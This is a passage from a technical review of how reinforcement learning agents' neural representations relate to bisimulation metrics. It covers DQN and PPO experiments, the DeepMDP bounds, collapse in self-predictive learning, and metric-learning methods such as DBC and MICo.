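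The five copies of each state have equal Q-values, so a correlation near 1 with Q-values implies that the network represented the copies almost identically. It had therefore learned to ignore the irrelevant feature. Unlike bisimulation, it spaced truly different states according to their Q-values rather than how their futures unfold.

Network size and the format of the input also affected how well networks grouped equivalent states. Networks just large enough to learn the optimal policy came closest to the bisimulation metric during training, while larger ones could fit the right Q-values without grouping equivalent states, although these trends were weak. Large networks also grouped equivalent states less when the irrelevant feature ran from 0 to 4 than when Albers and colleagues scaled it to between 0 and 1. The wider range made the inputs for bisimilar states less alike, and training did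 not fully remove the effect.

They then changed how the grid's actions worked, froze the hidden layer, and retrained only the output. Errors tended to be lower when the frozen layer was closer to the bisimulation metric and less dominated by the old Q-values. In another experiment, an extra signal trained the hidden layer's distances to be closer to the metric. This helped agents choose well when the irrelevant feature took moderately unfamiliar values, but made them choose worse when the values were extreme. It did so because, under the bisimulation metric, states in this grid with different best actions are on average barely farther apart than states with the same best action (0.144 against 0.141). If distances follow Q-values instead, they are almost twice as far apart (0.333 against 0.175). Under the metric, a disturbance that the network has not fully learned to ignore can therefore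 more easily push a state towards the wrong action.

Exact bisimulation distances are out of reach for Atari, so Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, used simpler measures on Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. One of them is

dynamics awareness = 1 − (average distance to the next state) / (average distance to a random state)

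This measure is high when the network places successive states close together. Training raised it in Freeway but lowered it considerably in Space Invaders and Breakout. In those two games, it was already high before training, probably because successive frames look alike and random weights partly preserve that similarity. Training therefore made these two networks' representations depend less on appearance, without bringing states closer to the ones they lead to. Bisimulation doesn't require successive states to be close, so we can't infer much from the drop about whether the networks follow it.

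Wang and colleagues also found that value became a much smoother function of the representation. On average, the ratio of the difference in two states' values to the distance between their representations fell sharply. This fits the idea that value-based training organises states by value. But the ratio would also fall if all activations grew larger, so it is only weak evidence that the states were rearranged.

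### One maze, two algorithms

The experiments described so far each studied one kind of agent. Halvagal and colleagues compared two in the same maze, a DQN and an agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, the network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The part of the network that computes these probabilities is the actor. Another part, the critic, estimates the value of each state, and the algorithm compares outcomes with that estimate. In this experiment, the actor and critic shared one encoder.

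To reach the goal of the maze, the agent must choose between two branches six times. It sees the maze from above, can move in four directions, and receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Both networks had two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by two ordinary layers of 128 units. They differed only in their outputs, and both learned to solve the maze.

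The DQN gave similar representations to homomorphic states, which match once their actions are relabelled, but not to states that merely shared a best action, while PPO did the opposite. Each pattern appeared before the agent's performance peaked. The DQN's pattern was clearest in the two later layers and among states deep in the maze's tree of branches, which are the most numerous and so dominate the overall average.

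Many homomorphic pairs also share a best action, which could confuse the comparison. Suppose a network sorted states purely by best action, giving all pairs that share one the same high similarity and all other pairs the same lower one. Because 62% of homomorphic pairs share a best action, their average similarity would be 62% of the way from the lower value to the higher one. The average for all pairs would be only 30% of the way up, so homomorphic pairs would appear quite similar. In PPO they stayed near the overall average, which suggests that its network was not sorting purely by action either.

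In the reverse case, only 5% of same-action pairs are homomorphic, so a network that sorted purely by homomorphism would put them 5% of the way up, barely distinguishable from the 2.4% for all pairs. This overlap seems too small to explain the slight rise in the DQN's same-action similarity, although Halvagal and colleagues attribute the rise to it. More likely, the similarity rises because a DQN must output a separate value for each action, and so has to keep some information about which one is best.

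The two algorithms also learn from different data. PPO uses the current policy's recent behaviour, while a DQN repeatedly replays old experience. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers trained a third kind of agent, Deep SARSA, which learns Q-values like a DQN but learns from its current behaviour like PPO. Its learning target uses the estimated value of the action the agent takes in the next state, whereas a DQN's uses the highest estimated value among the available actions. In a smaller maze with four levels of branches, Deep SARSA grouped homomorphic states as the DQN did, and grouped states only weakly by action.

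This is good evidence that the learning objective matters more than how the agent collects its data. However, Deep SARSA needed help to learn, so the researchers added rewards based on distance to the goal. These rewards do not change which policy is optimal, but they make distance to the goal part of the training signal, and homomorphic states are always equally far from the goal.

### Structure, or only value?

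The DQN's grouping of homomorphic states does not establish that it has learned the maze's structure. These states always have equal optimal values, so a network that encoded only the distance to the goal would also represent them similarly. Halvagal and colleagues attribute their result to the DQN learning a good encoding of value, which in this maze produces the same groups as the homomorphism. They also found that the DQN's value estimates were more accurate than those of PPO's critic. Their data are therefore compatible with a DQN that encodes nothing about the future except value and what it needs to choose an action.

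This reading also explains why the DQN hardly grouped states by best action. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent 20 steps from the goal has a Q-value of about 0.826 for stepping towards the goal and about 0.810 for stepping away. A position 60 steps from the goal has a value of about 0.553. The difference in value between the good and bad actions is thus roughly one seventeenth of the difference between the two positions. Training that penalises errors in the Q-values will therefore mostly shape the network to get the distance to the goal right, even though the small differences between actions determine what the agent does.

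Separating the two explanations requires states with equal values but different futures. The room and corridor described earlier are an example, since both have a value of 0.9 but the reward comes a step later from the corridor. A network that tracked structure would represent the two differently, while one that tracked only value would not need to. The maze comparison did not include such a test. Albers and colleagues came closer with their small grid, where they compared both possibilities directly and found that the trained DQN followed Q-values more closely than bisimulation.

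Halvagal and colleagues also tested two tasks without a known exact homomorphism, using mirror images as a partial substitute. In Cartpole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, they compared 500 random states with their reflections. Both algorithms gave similar representations to states with the same action and opposite ones to states with different actions, but only the DQN represented mirror images more similarly than random pairs.

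The effect was weaker in Pong, where the researchers analysed publicly available trained agents. The DQN's representations of mirror images were only slightly more similar than those of random pairs. PPO grouped states by action only in its later layers, most strongly in the actor's output stage, where some grouping is unavoidable because that stage computes the action. The researchers suggest that convolutional layers, which look at small patches of the image, may be poorly suited to capturing a symmetry of the whole screen.

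These results make it less likely that the difference between the algorithms is specific to one maze. But they can't show that DQNs learn more than value, because mirror-image states also have equal values.

### What actors and critics keep

PPO contains both kinds of objective, since its actor learns to choose actions and its critic learns to predict reward. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, gave each its own encoder and compared the results with a shared one. They trained PPO and two related algorithms on Procgen's 16 games and estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For PPO, separating the encoders changed the information in each as follows:

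| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are successive | −96% | +324% |

They explain the pattern with an invented assembly line on which an agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. An ideal actor needs only two representations, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and the current one gives no information about which will come next. An ideal critic must represent how much reward is still to come, which depends on how many parts remain, but its representation doesn't indicate whether the current part is defective. So the most compact representation for choosing actions follows action similarity, the most compact one for predicting reward follows value similarity, and neither is sufficient for the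 other task.

In the second row of the table, the actor also gained information about future reward, even though it no longer had to predict it. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the data the agent collected. The critic's estimates influence which actions PPO reinforces, and with a separate critic the agent visited states whose images carried more information about future reward. The actor's encoder extracted about the same share of that information as before. When trained agents are compared, a difference between their representations can therefore come from their experience, even if neither encoder is better at extracting the information.

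A representation that follows bisimulation keeps enough information to predict the next reward and the next group of equivalent states after any action. Garcin and colleagues tested for a related property, the Markov property, which means that the representation's current state is enough to predict what follows. A representation has this property if the quantities in the last two rows of the table are both at their maximum. Separation pushed these quantities in opposite directions in both networks, and their sum did not correlate significantly with performance. The agents therefore had little to gain in their training games from a representation that could fully predict the future.

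This fits the maze results, where PPO's shared encoder grouped states by action. But PPO can also produce a network with a lot of information about value and dynamics if a separate encoder serves only the critic. The output an encoder has to support seems to matter more than the algorithm. The two studies support each other only in part, however, because mutual information measures what a representation contains but not how it arranges states.

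### What happens in a new task

If value-based training captured structure that other tasks share, it should help the agent learn those tasks. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and then trained them on another game. The table gives average scores on the second game at the end of training, without and with the earlier training.

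| First game | Second game | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

After earlier training on another game, the DQN scored higher in five of the six cases and PPO in one. But each figure averages only three training runs, and most of the DQN's gains are smaller than the variation between runs. Only the gain from Space Invaders to Breakout clearly exceeds that variation, and the DQN's largest change is a loss, from Space Invaders to Pong. QRDQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns, improved in three of five cases, excluding one with inconsistent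 published figures. When the researchers trained on the first game for 200 million steps, with a single run each, transfer was neutral or negative. They suspect that networks lose some of their ability to learn after such long training.

The researchers attribute the DQN's one failure to a change in the direction of the games' symmetry, which is vertical in Space Invaders and Breakout and horizontal in Pong. But going from Breakout to Pong involves the same change, and the DQN's score rose slightly. Going from Breakout to Space Invaders keeps the direction, and the score hardly changed. The DQN also handled rotated training images better than PPO did. The researchers acknowledge that all of this is a correlation between algorithms. Showing that grouping homomorphic states causes better transfer would require, for example, adding that grouping to PPO and seeing whether its transfer improves.

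Value-based representations may also transfer badly. Suppose two positions in a maze are both ten steps from the goal. If the goal moves, one may now be two steps away and the other eighteen. A network that merged them because their values were equal has discarded the information needed to give them different values.

Wang and colleagues trained DQNs to reach one goal in a simple maze, froze the encoder, and trained a new value network on top of it for each of 173 goals. Some networks used the standard activation function, ReLU, and others used FTA, which leaves only a few units active at a time. Many ReLU networks learned quickly when the new goal was near the original one, but did much worse than a network trained from scratch when the new goal was far away. Almost all FTA networks did better than networks trained from scratch, and their performance dropped little at distant goals.

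Every FTA network scored higher than every ReLU network on what Wang and colleagues call diversity, which is high when a network represents states with similar values differently. Among the ReLU networks, those with low diversity transferred worse. FTA networks also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that diversity caused the difference in transfer. Even the FTA networks did not represent the maze in a form that could be used directly for a new goal. When the new value estimate had to be a weighted sum of the frozen activations, the researchers could not get any of the networks to transfer successfully.

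## Does learning to predict rewards and next states produce such representations?

Ordinary value-based training doesn't determine whether an encoder merges two bisimilar states or keeps them apart. Bisimulation depends only on rewards and transitions, so one might train the encoder to predict both. Gelada and colleagues did this in DeepMDP. They also proved limits on how much two states can differ in value, or in bisimulation distance, if their representations are close.

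### Two losses and a smoothness condition

Besides the encoder φ, a DeepMDP has two learned parts: a reward model R̄, which predicts the reward from the representation and an action, and a transition model P̄, which predicts the next representation. Training minimises two losses:

- the reward-prediction loss, L_R = |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|;
- the self-prediction loss, L_P, which is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted next representations and the representations of the states that actually follow.

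If each action has only one possible result, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the predicted and actual next representations. Gelada and colleagues made this assumption in their experiments.

The proofs require the model to be smooth as well as accurate, because an accurate model could still predict very different futures from two nearly identical representations. The smoothness condition, called Lipschitz continuity, means that if two representations are a distance x apart, their predicted rewards differ by at most K_R·x and their predicted next representations are at most K_P·x apart. Gelada and colleagues also assume that K_P is less than 1/γ, which is about 1.11 when γ is 0.9.

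Each step can stretch a gap between two representations by a factor of K_P, while discounting shrinks its importance by γ. If the product γK_P is below 1, the reward differences over the whole future add up to at most K times the original gap, where

K = K_R·(1 + γK_P + (γK_P)² + …) = K_R/(1 − γK_P)

Gelada and colleagues call the assumption relatively strong. It rules out models in which small differences keep growing quickly, but it is not needed if episodes end after a finite time.

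### What the theorems guarantee

Let L_R and L_P now stand for the largest losses over all states and actions. Theorem 1 limits the difference in Q-values between two states s and t:

|Q^π(s, a) − Q^π(t, a)| ≤ K·‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ + 2(L_R + γK·L_P)/(1 − γ)

It applies to policies that choose actions from the representation and whose values in the model change by at most K per unit of distance. The model's own optimal policy is one such policy.

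The proof uses the model to compare the real Q-values of s and t in three steps. The first compares the real Q-value of s with the model's Q-value at φ(s). The second compares the model's Q-values at φ(s) and φ(t), which differ by at most K times the distance between φ(s) and φ(t). The third compares the model's Q-value at φ(t) with the real Q-value of t. In the first and third steps, the two values differ by at most (L_R + γK·L_P)/(1 − γ), because each predicted step can add a new error and the discounted errors accumulate.

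Theorem 3 gives a similar bound on the bisimulation distance:

d(s, t) ≤ (1 − γ)K·‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ + 2(L_R + γK·L_P)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and K_R and K_P are both 1, so that K is 10, and two states have representations 0.02 apart. With a perfect model, their Q-values differ by at most 0.2, on a scale where values can reach 10. If both losses are 0.01, the second term in Theorem 1 adds 2 × (0.01 + 0.09)/0.1 = 2, and the bound rises to 2.2. The corresponding limit on the bisimulation distance is 0.22. Small prediction errors can therefore loosen the bound much more than a small distance between representations does. With a smoother model, where K_P is 0.5, the same losses give a bound of about 0.56 on the Q-values.

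### Similar futures need not be close

Both theorems imply that states close together in the representation have similar futures, but neither implies that states with similar futures are close together.

An encoder that copies the whole observation shows why. If φ(s) = s and the two models are the true reward and transition functions, both losses are zero. But in the five rooms, this encoder places s1 and its blue twin s2 as far apart as their pictures, although their bisimulation distance is 0. Gelada and colleagues point out that their results hold for this encoder, which makes the results useful for models that predict observations directly. More generally, *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) shows that in an MDP, if the observation can be reconstructed from an encoder's output, that output also contains enough information to predict rewards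 and the encoder's next output.

The smoothness condition only helps separate states that have different consequences. Suppose the nearly identical pictures of s1 and s3 are 0.1 apart. Their rewards for Left differ by 1, so with the copying encoder, K_R must be at least 10. A penalty on steep models would push s1 and s3 apart. It would not pull s1 and s2 together, because a smooth model can make the same prediction at two distant points.

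The opposite failure occurs if no state ever gives a reward. An encoder that outputs the same list of numbers for every state then also has zero loss, because the reward model always predicts 0 and the transition model always predicts that list. This is consistent with the theorems, since all states are bisimilar when there are no rewards, but the representation is useless for any later task.

Rare rewards create nearly the same situation. If one transition in a thousand gives a reward of 1, the constant encoder has an average reward-prediction loss of only 0.001 and a self-prediction loss of 0. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes a related problem in sparse-reward tasks, where policy-dependent bisimulation distances collapse because the reward differences vanish.

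### States the policy rarely reaches

No one can measure the largest loss over every state of a large task. Networks instead minimise the average loss over the states in their training data. Theorem 2 covers this case for states that a policy visits, with L_R and L_P now standing for averages under that policy:

|V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ K·‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ + (L_R + γK·L_P)/(1 − γ) · (1/p(s) + 1/p(t))

Here p(s) is the fraction of time the policy spends in state s, and the last bracket replaces the factor of 2. If the policy spends 1% of its time in each of the two states, the bracket equals 200. With losses of 0.01 and the other numbers as before, the bound is above 200, which is useless when no value exceeds 10. Losses a hundred times smaller would reduce the error term to 2, but it would still be 20 if the policy spent only 0.1% of its time in each state.

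The bound weakens because a low average error can include large errors in rarely visited states. An average reward error of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.01 everywhere, or an error of 1 in a state the policy occupies 1% of the time and no error elsewhere. States the policy never reaches have no bound. Gelada and colleagues expected that a version of Theorem 3 for average losses was possible, but did not prove one.

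### What DeepMDP learned in practice

The theorems allow an encoder to keep every detail of appearance, so only experiments can show whether training discards any. Gelada and colleagues built DonutWorld, a task in which an agent moves around a ring-shaped track and earns reward for clockwise progress. The agent sees a 32-by-32 greyscale picture, but the agent's x and y coordinates determine everything that follows. The encoder had to compress each picture into two numbers. For comparison, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then redraws it.

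In DeepMDP's representation, the distances from one chosen position to the others recovered the agent's location on the ring-shaped track. The autoencoder's distances were less meaningful, even when it reconstructed the images almost perfectly. Pixel similarity cannot easily explain DeepMDP's result, because the agent is a single white pixel, and moving it a short way changes about as many pixels as moving it across the ring.

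A second version had four identical tracks. The agent started on one of them at random and could not switch, so matching positions on different tracks were bisimilar. DeepMDP gave these positions almost identical representations. The theorems do not require this, since an encoder that copied its input would also have had zero loss. One likely reason is that each representation had only two numbers, which left little room to encode the track as well as the position. A training penalty on steep models may also have favoured a simpler representation. The evidence is a set of maps for selected states, with no numerical comparison with the bisimulation metric.

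Gelada and colleagues added the two DeepMDP losses to C51 for Atari. C51 is a relative of the DQN that estimates the probabilities of different returns instead of only their average. The added losses and C51's own loss trained the same encoder. They ran each agent three times on 60 games. The best average score during training was higher with the DeepMDP losses in 44 games, lower in 14 and equal in two. The effect varied widely between games. Adding the losses raised the score from 2,926 to 11,846 in Wizard of Wor and lowered it from 28,694 to 11,224 in Private Eye. Predicting the next representation also worked better as an extra task for C51 than redrawing the current frame or predicting the next frame.

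Higher scores don't show that the encoder had moved closer to bisimulation, and two further tests complicate that explanation. In the first, the self-prediction loss alone helped as much as both losses together, while the reward-prediction loss alone made performance collapse in Seaquest. A result from Ni and colleagues suggests why reward prediction might be redundant here. If the network can compute accurate optimal Q-values from its representation and can also predict the next representation, then rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward:

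reward = Q(now, action) − γ · (average of the best Q-value in the next state)

An agent that learns Q-values accurately therefore already has a signal that ties its representation to reward.

In the second test, Gelada and colleagues removed that signal by training the encoder only on DeepMDP's two losses. The representation collapsed to zero for every state. They tried larger batches of experience to include more varied rewards in each, but this did not solve the problem. The agent did about as well as one whose encoder kept its random starting weights only when they also trained the encoder to redraw the frame. In DonutWorld, the representation had also started near zero, but the reward-prediction loss eventually moved it away from zero.

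### Why later methods hold the target still

Self-prediction can collapse because the encoder produces both the input to the prediction and its target. With a linear transition model, halving every number in the representation cuts the squared error to a quarter without improving the predictions. Training in DeepMDP could change the encoder through both the input and the target, so it could lower the loss by making the target easier to predict.

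Most later methods detach the target. When training calculates how to change the encoder's weights, it treats the next representation as a fixed list of numbers, an operation called stop-gradient. *R2R2* (2026) uses the current standard form:

‖T(φ(s), a) − stop-gradient(φ(s′))‖²

where T is the transition model and s′ is the next state. Another option is to compute the target with a slowly changing average of the encoder's past weights. According to *VPFlow* (2026), recent self-predictive methods still depend on such devices or on additional losses designed to prevent collapse.

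The constant solution still has zero loss when the target is detached, but training may avoid it. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why. The argument is easiest to follow for an encoder that assigns each state one number, z, and a transition model that multiplies z by p to predict the next state's number, z′.

1. Suppose p is always the best possible multiplier for the current encoder. The errors e = pz − z′ must then be uncorrelated with z, meaning that the average of z·e is zero. Otherwise, a different p would predict better.
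2. With the target detached, training changes each state's z in proportion to −p·e, and changes states that occur more often by more.
3. The sum of z² over all states therefore changes in proportion to the average of −p·z·e, which is zero.

The sum of squares stays constant, so the representation cannot shrink to zero. If the encoder produces only one number per state, all states could end up with the same nonzero value. If it produces several, the same argument shows that the sums of their products also stay constant. If the numbers start out unrelated across states, they can't become copies of each other, and at most one of them can become constant. In small random tasks, Tang and colleagues saw the numbers start to become copies when they either let training adjust the target or added noise to p.

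They also studied which features the encoder keeps. Suppose every transition is as likely as its reverse and all states are equally common. Training then tends to favour the features that are easiest to predict one step ahead, which are the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix. For example, if a building has two wings joined by one rarely used door, the wing the agent is in would be such a feature. Rewards play no part in this analysis. A feature that never changes during an episode, such as the colour of the walls, is perfectly predictable, so it would be among the first the encoder keeps. The track in the four-track DonutWorld is a feature of this kind. Detached self-prediction by itself can therefore favour irrelevant information that bisimulation removes.

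The proof covers linear encoders and infinitely small training steps. With steps of ordinary size, Tang and colleagues found that representations tend to collapse partially. Training can also stall before it finds the most predictable features, particularly if transitions are far from symmetric. Ni and colleagues extended the result to models that account for the agent's action, to agents that remember past observations and to averaged targets. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analysed a version with a separate predictor for each action.

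Ni and colleagues also tested deep networks on four simulated robots. The encoder's output initially had 50 independent dimensions. When training could adjust the target, the number of independent dimensions and the agents' scores both fell sharply. Detached and averaged targets reduced both declines. In 20 small grid worlds with sparse rewards, however, only averaged targets preserved the independent dimensions, although the linear theory gives both kinds of target the same guarantee.

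They then added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the robots' observations. Agents that predicted their own next representation coped much better than agents that predicted the next observation. But these distractors took new random values at every step, so they are the easiest kind for self-prediction to leave out of the representation. A distractor that stays the same from step to step would be a harder test.

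Ponce, Terver and colleagues studied the same devices outside reinforcement learning in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2025). They proved that training with a detached or averaged target does not, in general, minimise any smooth function, so a falling loss is not a reliable sign of progress. If such training converges, it generally avoids collapse, whereas linear networks trained without these devices always collapse. In their video experiments, though, training did not appear to converge with either target.

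### What the reward signal adds

In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied DeepMDP's combination of losses without a detached target. (JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a common name for networks trained by self-prediction.) They proved that in deterministic tasks, if both losses reach exactly zero, observations that are not bisimilar must have different representations. Like DeepMDP's theorems, this result does not require bisimilar observations to have the same representation, as they point out.

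Their experiment tested whether those observations merge anyway. Each picture contained zero to eight objects, the agent could add or remove one, and only one count gave a reward. Although there were only two reward values, the encoder formed nine clusters, one for each count. Two pictures without a reward can still have different futures, because the same additions or removals may lead to the rewarded count from one and not from the other. With only the reward-prediction loss, the counts formed three rough groups, and with only the self-prediction loss, all the counts collapsed into one cluster. The encoder needed both losses to separate the states by their distance from the reward.

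A separately trained decoder could not recover the objects' shapes, colours or positions from the representation. The positions changed randomly at every step, so keeping them would have made the next representation harder to predict. Shape and colour stayed fixed throughout an episode, so the encoder could have kept them without making prediction much harder. Training can therefore discard details of appearance even when neither loss requires it. However, the clusters sometimes spread out again later in training, and the published plots show them at their most compact.

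When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward with 256 random functions of the picture, the encoder kept the positions and some information about shapes and colours, but it no longer organised pictures by count. So the prediction target determined which differences between pictures the encoder kept.

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested the case in which self-prediction and bisimulation disagree most. An easily visible small patch in the corner of each picture was in one of two states, chosen at random at every step, and the agent earned a reward if its action matched the patch. The patch therefore fully determined the right action, but its next state was unpredictable. A probe trained on representations from pure self-prediction identified the patch's state with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The representation still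 described the moving background in many dimensions, so it had not collapsed. Changing the encoder's output from 16 numbers to 1,024 made little difference.

Adding reward prediction raised the probe's accuracy to 100%. In related tests, the same combination kept the features that affected reward and dropped those that didn't, whether or not the agent could control them. Rewards for only 2% of the transitions raised accuracy to 77%. The reason for the failure should carry over to richer tasks, but the percentages may not, because these are small artificial pictures with one feature to find.

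In a navigation task studied in *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), the reward-prediction loss fell almost to zero early in training and barely influenced the representation. The researchers left this loss out of their main experiments and relied on transitions and additional losses.

How far ahead a network predicts also affects its representations. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) trained a linear network on numbered positions along a line. Each position had its own input unit, so all the inputs were equally dissimilar, and the network had to predict where a jump would lead. The last hidden layer arranged the positions according to the structure of the line when the jumps could be long, but not when they were short. Prediction can therefore create an organisation that is absent from the inputs, but predicting one step ahead may not be enough.

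Results in full agents are mixed. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that adding a self-prediction loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) use linear models to offer a partial explanation. They find that self-prediction helps alongside value learning, while reconstructing the observation can give more useful features when used alone. DeepMDP's Atari results fit this account, since self-prediction improved C51 in most games but collapsed without C51's own loss.

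## Does it help to train distances to match bisimulation directly?

DeepMDP's losses guarantee that states close together in the representation have similar futures, but they don't push bisimilar states together. A more direct approach is to work out how far apart two states should be and train the encoder to put them at that distance. The red room s1 and its blue twin s2 would then have a target distance of zero, and the loss would penalize an encoder that kept them apart.

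*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains distances to match bisimulation directly. DBC became a standard baseline for later work.

### From a pair of states to a target distance

DBC keeps the agent's past experience in a replay buffer and draws random pairs of states from it. For each pair, training goes through four steps:

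1. The encoder turns the two states into representations z₁ and z₂.
2. A learned transition model predicts the next representation of each, given the action that the agent took there. Each prediction is a normal distribution, with a mean and a spread.
3. The target distance is |r₁ − r₂| + γ·W₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards received and W₂ is the distance between the two predictions.
4. The encoder's weights change so that the distance between z₁ and z₂ (the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers) moves closer to the target. The loss is the square of the remaining error.

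Zhang and colleagues chose W₂, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, because it has a simple formula for normal distributions, so they don't have to solve a transport problem. They stop gradients from flowing through the predictions in the target. The encoder also learns from self-prediction and from SAC (soft actor-critic), the reinforcement learning algorithm that chooses DBC's actions.

DBC uses the policy-dependent version of bisimulation, so for a competent agent its target distance from s1 is 0.5 to s4 but 0 to both s2 and s3. The best actions in s1 and s3 are opposite, even though Zhang and colleagues argue that states close together under their metric are more likely to share best actions. SAC has to predict different Q-values for Left in these two rooms, so its loss pushes their representations apart again.

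The tests used simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as a walking figure and a running cheetah, and the agents saw only images. On plain backgrounds, SLAC, a method that learns by reconstructing the image, generally did best. With natural videos playing behind the robot, DBC did substantially better than SLAC, DeepMDP and two variants of DBC that replaced its metric loss with either reconstruction or contrastive prediction. A DBC agent trained in front of moving coloured circles could also work in front of natural videos it had never seen.

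In a simulated highway drive of 1,000 time steps, the DBC agent covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for plain SAC and 107 for DeepMDP. Its crashes were less violent than SAC's but more violent than DeepMDP's. In a t-SNE map of its representation, scenes were close together whether a dark wall, a bright car or a truck blocked the right-hand side, though such maps are weak evidence about distances in the representation.

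This was good evidence for the method in 2020, but the choice of baselines was its weak point. The main video comparison left out plain SAC, which has no special representation loss and got further than DeepMDP in the driving task.

### Samples in place of transport

DBC avoids the transport problem by assuming that next states are normally distributed. In 2021, Castro, Kastner, Panangaden and Rowland proposed a distance that avoids both, called MICo (matching under independent couplings). Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, give its definition as

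u(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ · (average of u(s′, t′))

where s′ and t′ are next states drawn independently, one from each state. The replay buffer already holds a next state for every stored state, so MICo needs no transition model.

MICo can assign a state a nonzero distance from itself. Suppose a corridor leads to s1 or s4 with equal probability, and the agent goes left in both rooms. The Wasserstein distance between the corridor's next-state distribution and itself is zero, because the two distributions are identical. MICo instead draws two next states independently. Half the time they are different rooms, which are 0.5 apart, so the average distance between them is 0.25. The corridor's distance from itself is therefore 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and so is its distance from an identical corridor with different wallpaper. In general, MICo gives bisimilar states a distance of zero only if both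 the policy and the task are deterministic.

The network has to represent these self-distances. As Roh, Bae and Choi (2026) explain in *PAMD*, MICo measures the distance between two representations as half the sum of their squared lengths plus a weight β times the angle between them. The lengths can encode the self-distances, so the angle can encode how the states differ.

SimSR (2022) measures distance as one minus the cosine similarity, which makes each state's distance to itself zero again, and it samples next states from a learned transition model. But cosine distance cannot exceed 2, while the distances it is supposed to match can reach 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. SimSR therefore cannot reproduce its target metric in general.

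DBC, MICo and SimSR also share a subtler error. The definition compares average rewards, but their losses compare single sampled rewards. An agent that still chooses at random earns 0.5 on average in both s1 and s2. But in half of the sampled pairs, it went left in one room and right in the other, so the rewards differ by 1. The average target is therefore 0.5, when it should be 0 because the rooms are bisimilar. RAP, also from 2022, corrects this by subtracting the variance of each reward from the average squared difference between sampled rewards, which gives the squared difference between the average rewards. Here that is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. RAP has to learn an extra model to estimate the variances.

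### Distances that explode or collapse

The target in all these methods depends on the encoder's own output, so errors can compound. In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) analysed two ways this goes wrong.

In an explosion, the representations keep moving further apart. Under the true dynamics, no two states can be further apart than the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ, which is 10 for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9. With a learned transition model, distances can exceed that limit. If the model predicts next states 1.2 times as far apart as the current ones, each update of the target multiplies the gap by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the gap grows without limit. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong saw DBC's representations explode in a version of Cartpole with rare rewards. To fix this, they shrink any representation, real or predicted, whose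 length exceeds half the limit.

Sparse rewards cause the opposite failure, collapse. In a deterministic task, the average distance between two states that the agent visits equals their average reward gap divided by 1 − γ. If one state in a thousand gives a reward of 1, two random states differ in reward about 0.2% of the time. With γ = 0.9, their average distance is then only 0.02, out of a maximum of 10. Before the agent has found any reward, every target distance is zero, so the metric loss trains the encoder to discard the information that the agent needs to find its first reward. The original bisimulation metric avoids this problem because it takes a maximum over actions, which includes rewards that the current policy never collects.

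To counter collapse, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added two training signals that do not depend on the task's reward. One is an intrinsic reward for reaching states that the transition model predicts badly. The other trains the encoder so that a small network can predict, from two successive representations, the action taken between them. In the sparse Cartpole task, plain SAC succeeded without distractors but failed when many random numbers were added to the observations, while their combination of the length limit and intrinsic rewards still solved the task. In Mountain Car, where reward comes only at the top of a hill, DBC with intrinsic rewards succeeded only when it also had the length limit. Intrinsic rewards help an agent explore regardless of its representation, so some of the gain may come from exploration rather than better distances.

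Work since then has changed the target, the distance or both. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* replaces the actual reward gap with the gap between random draws from a learned reward model, whose spread is kept above zero. Because two draws almost always differ, the expected distances stay positive even where all rewards are zero, as the paper proves. But the draws differ just as much for two pictures of the same state as for two different states, so this noise prevents a total collapse without helping the encoder learn which states to separate. The reward model also trains on rewards summed over several steps, which does add information because a reward can then separate the states that come shortly before it. The resulting agents, which also receive an exploration bonus based on the metric, did better than recent baselines in robot-arm tasks and mazes.

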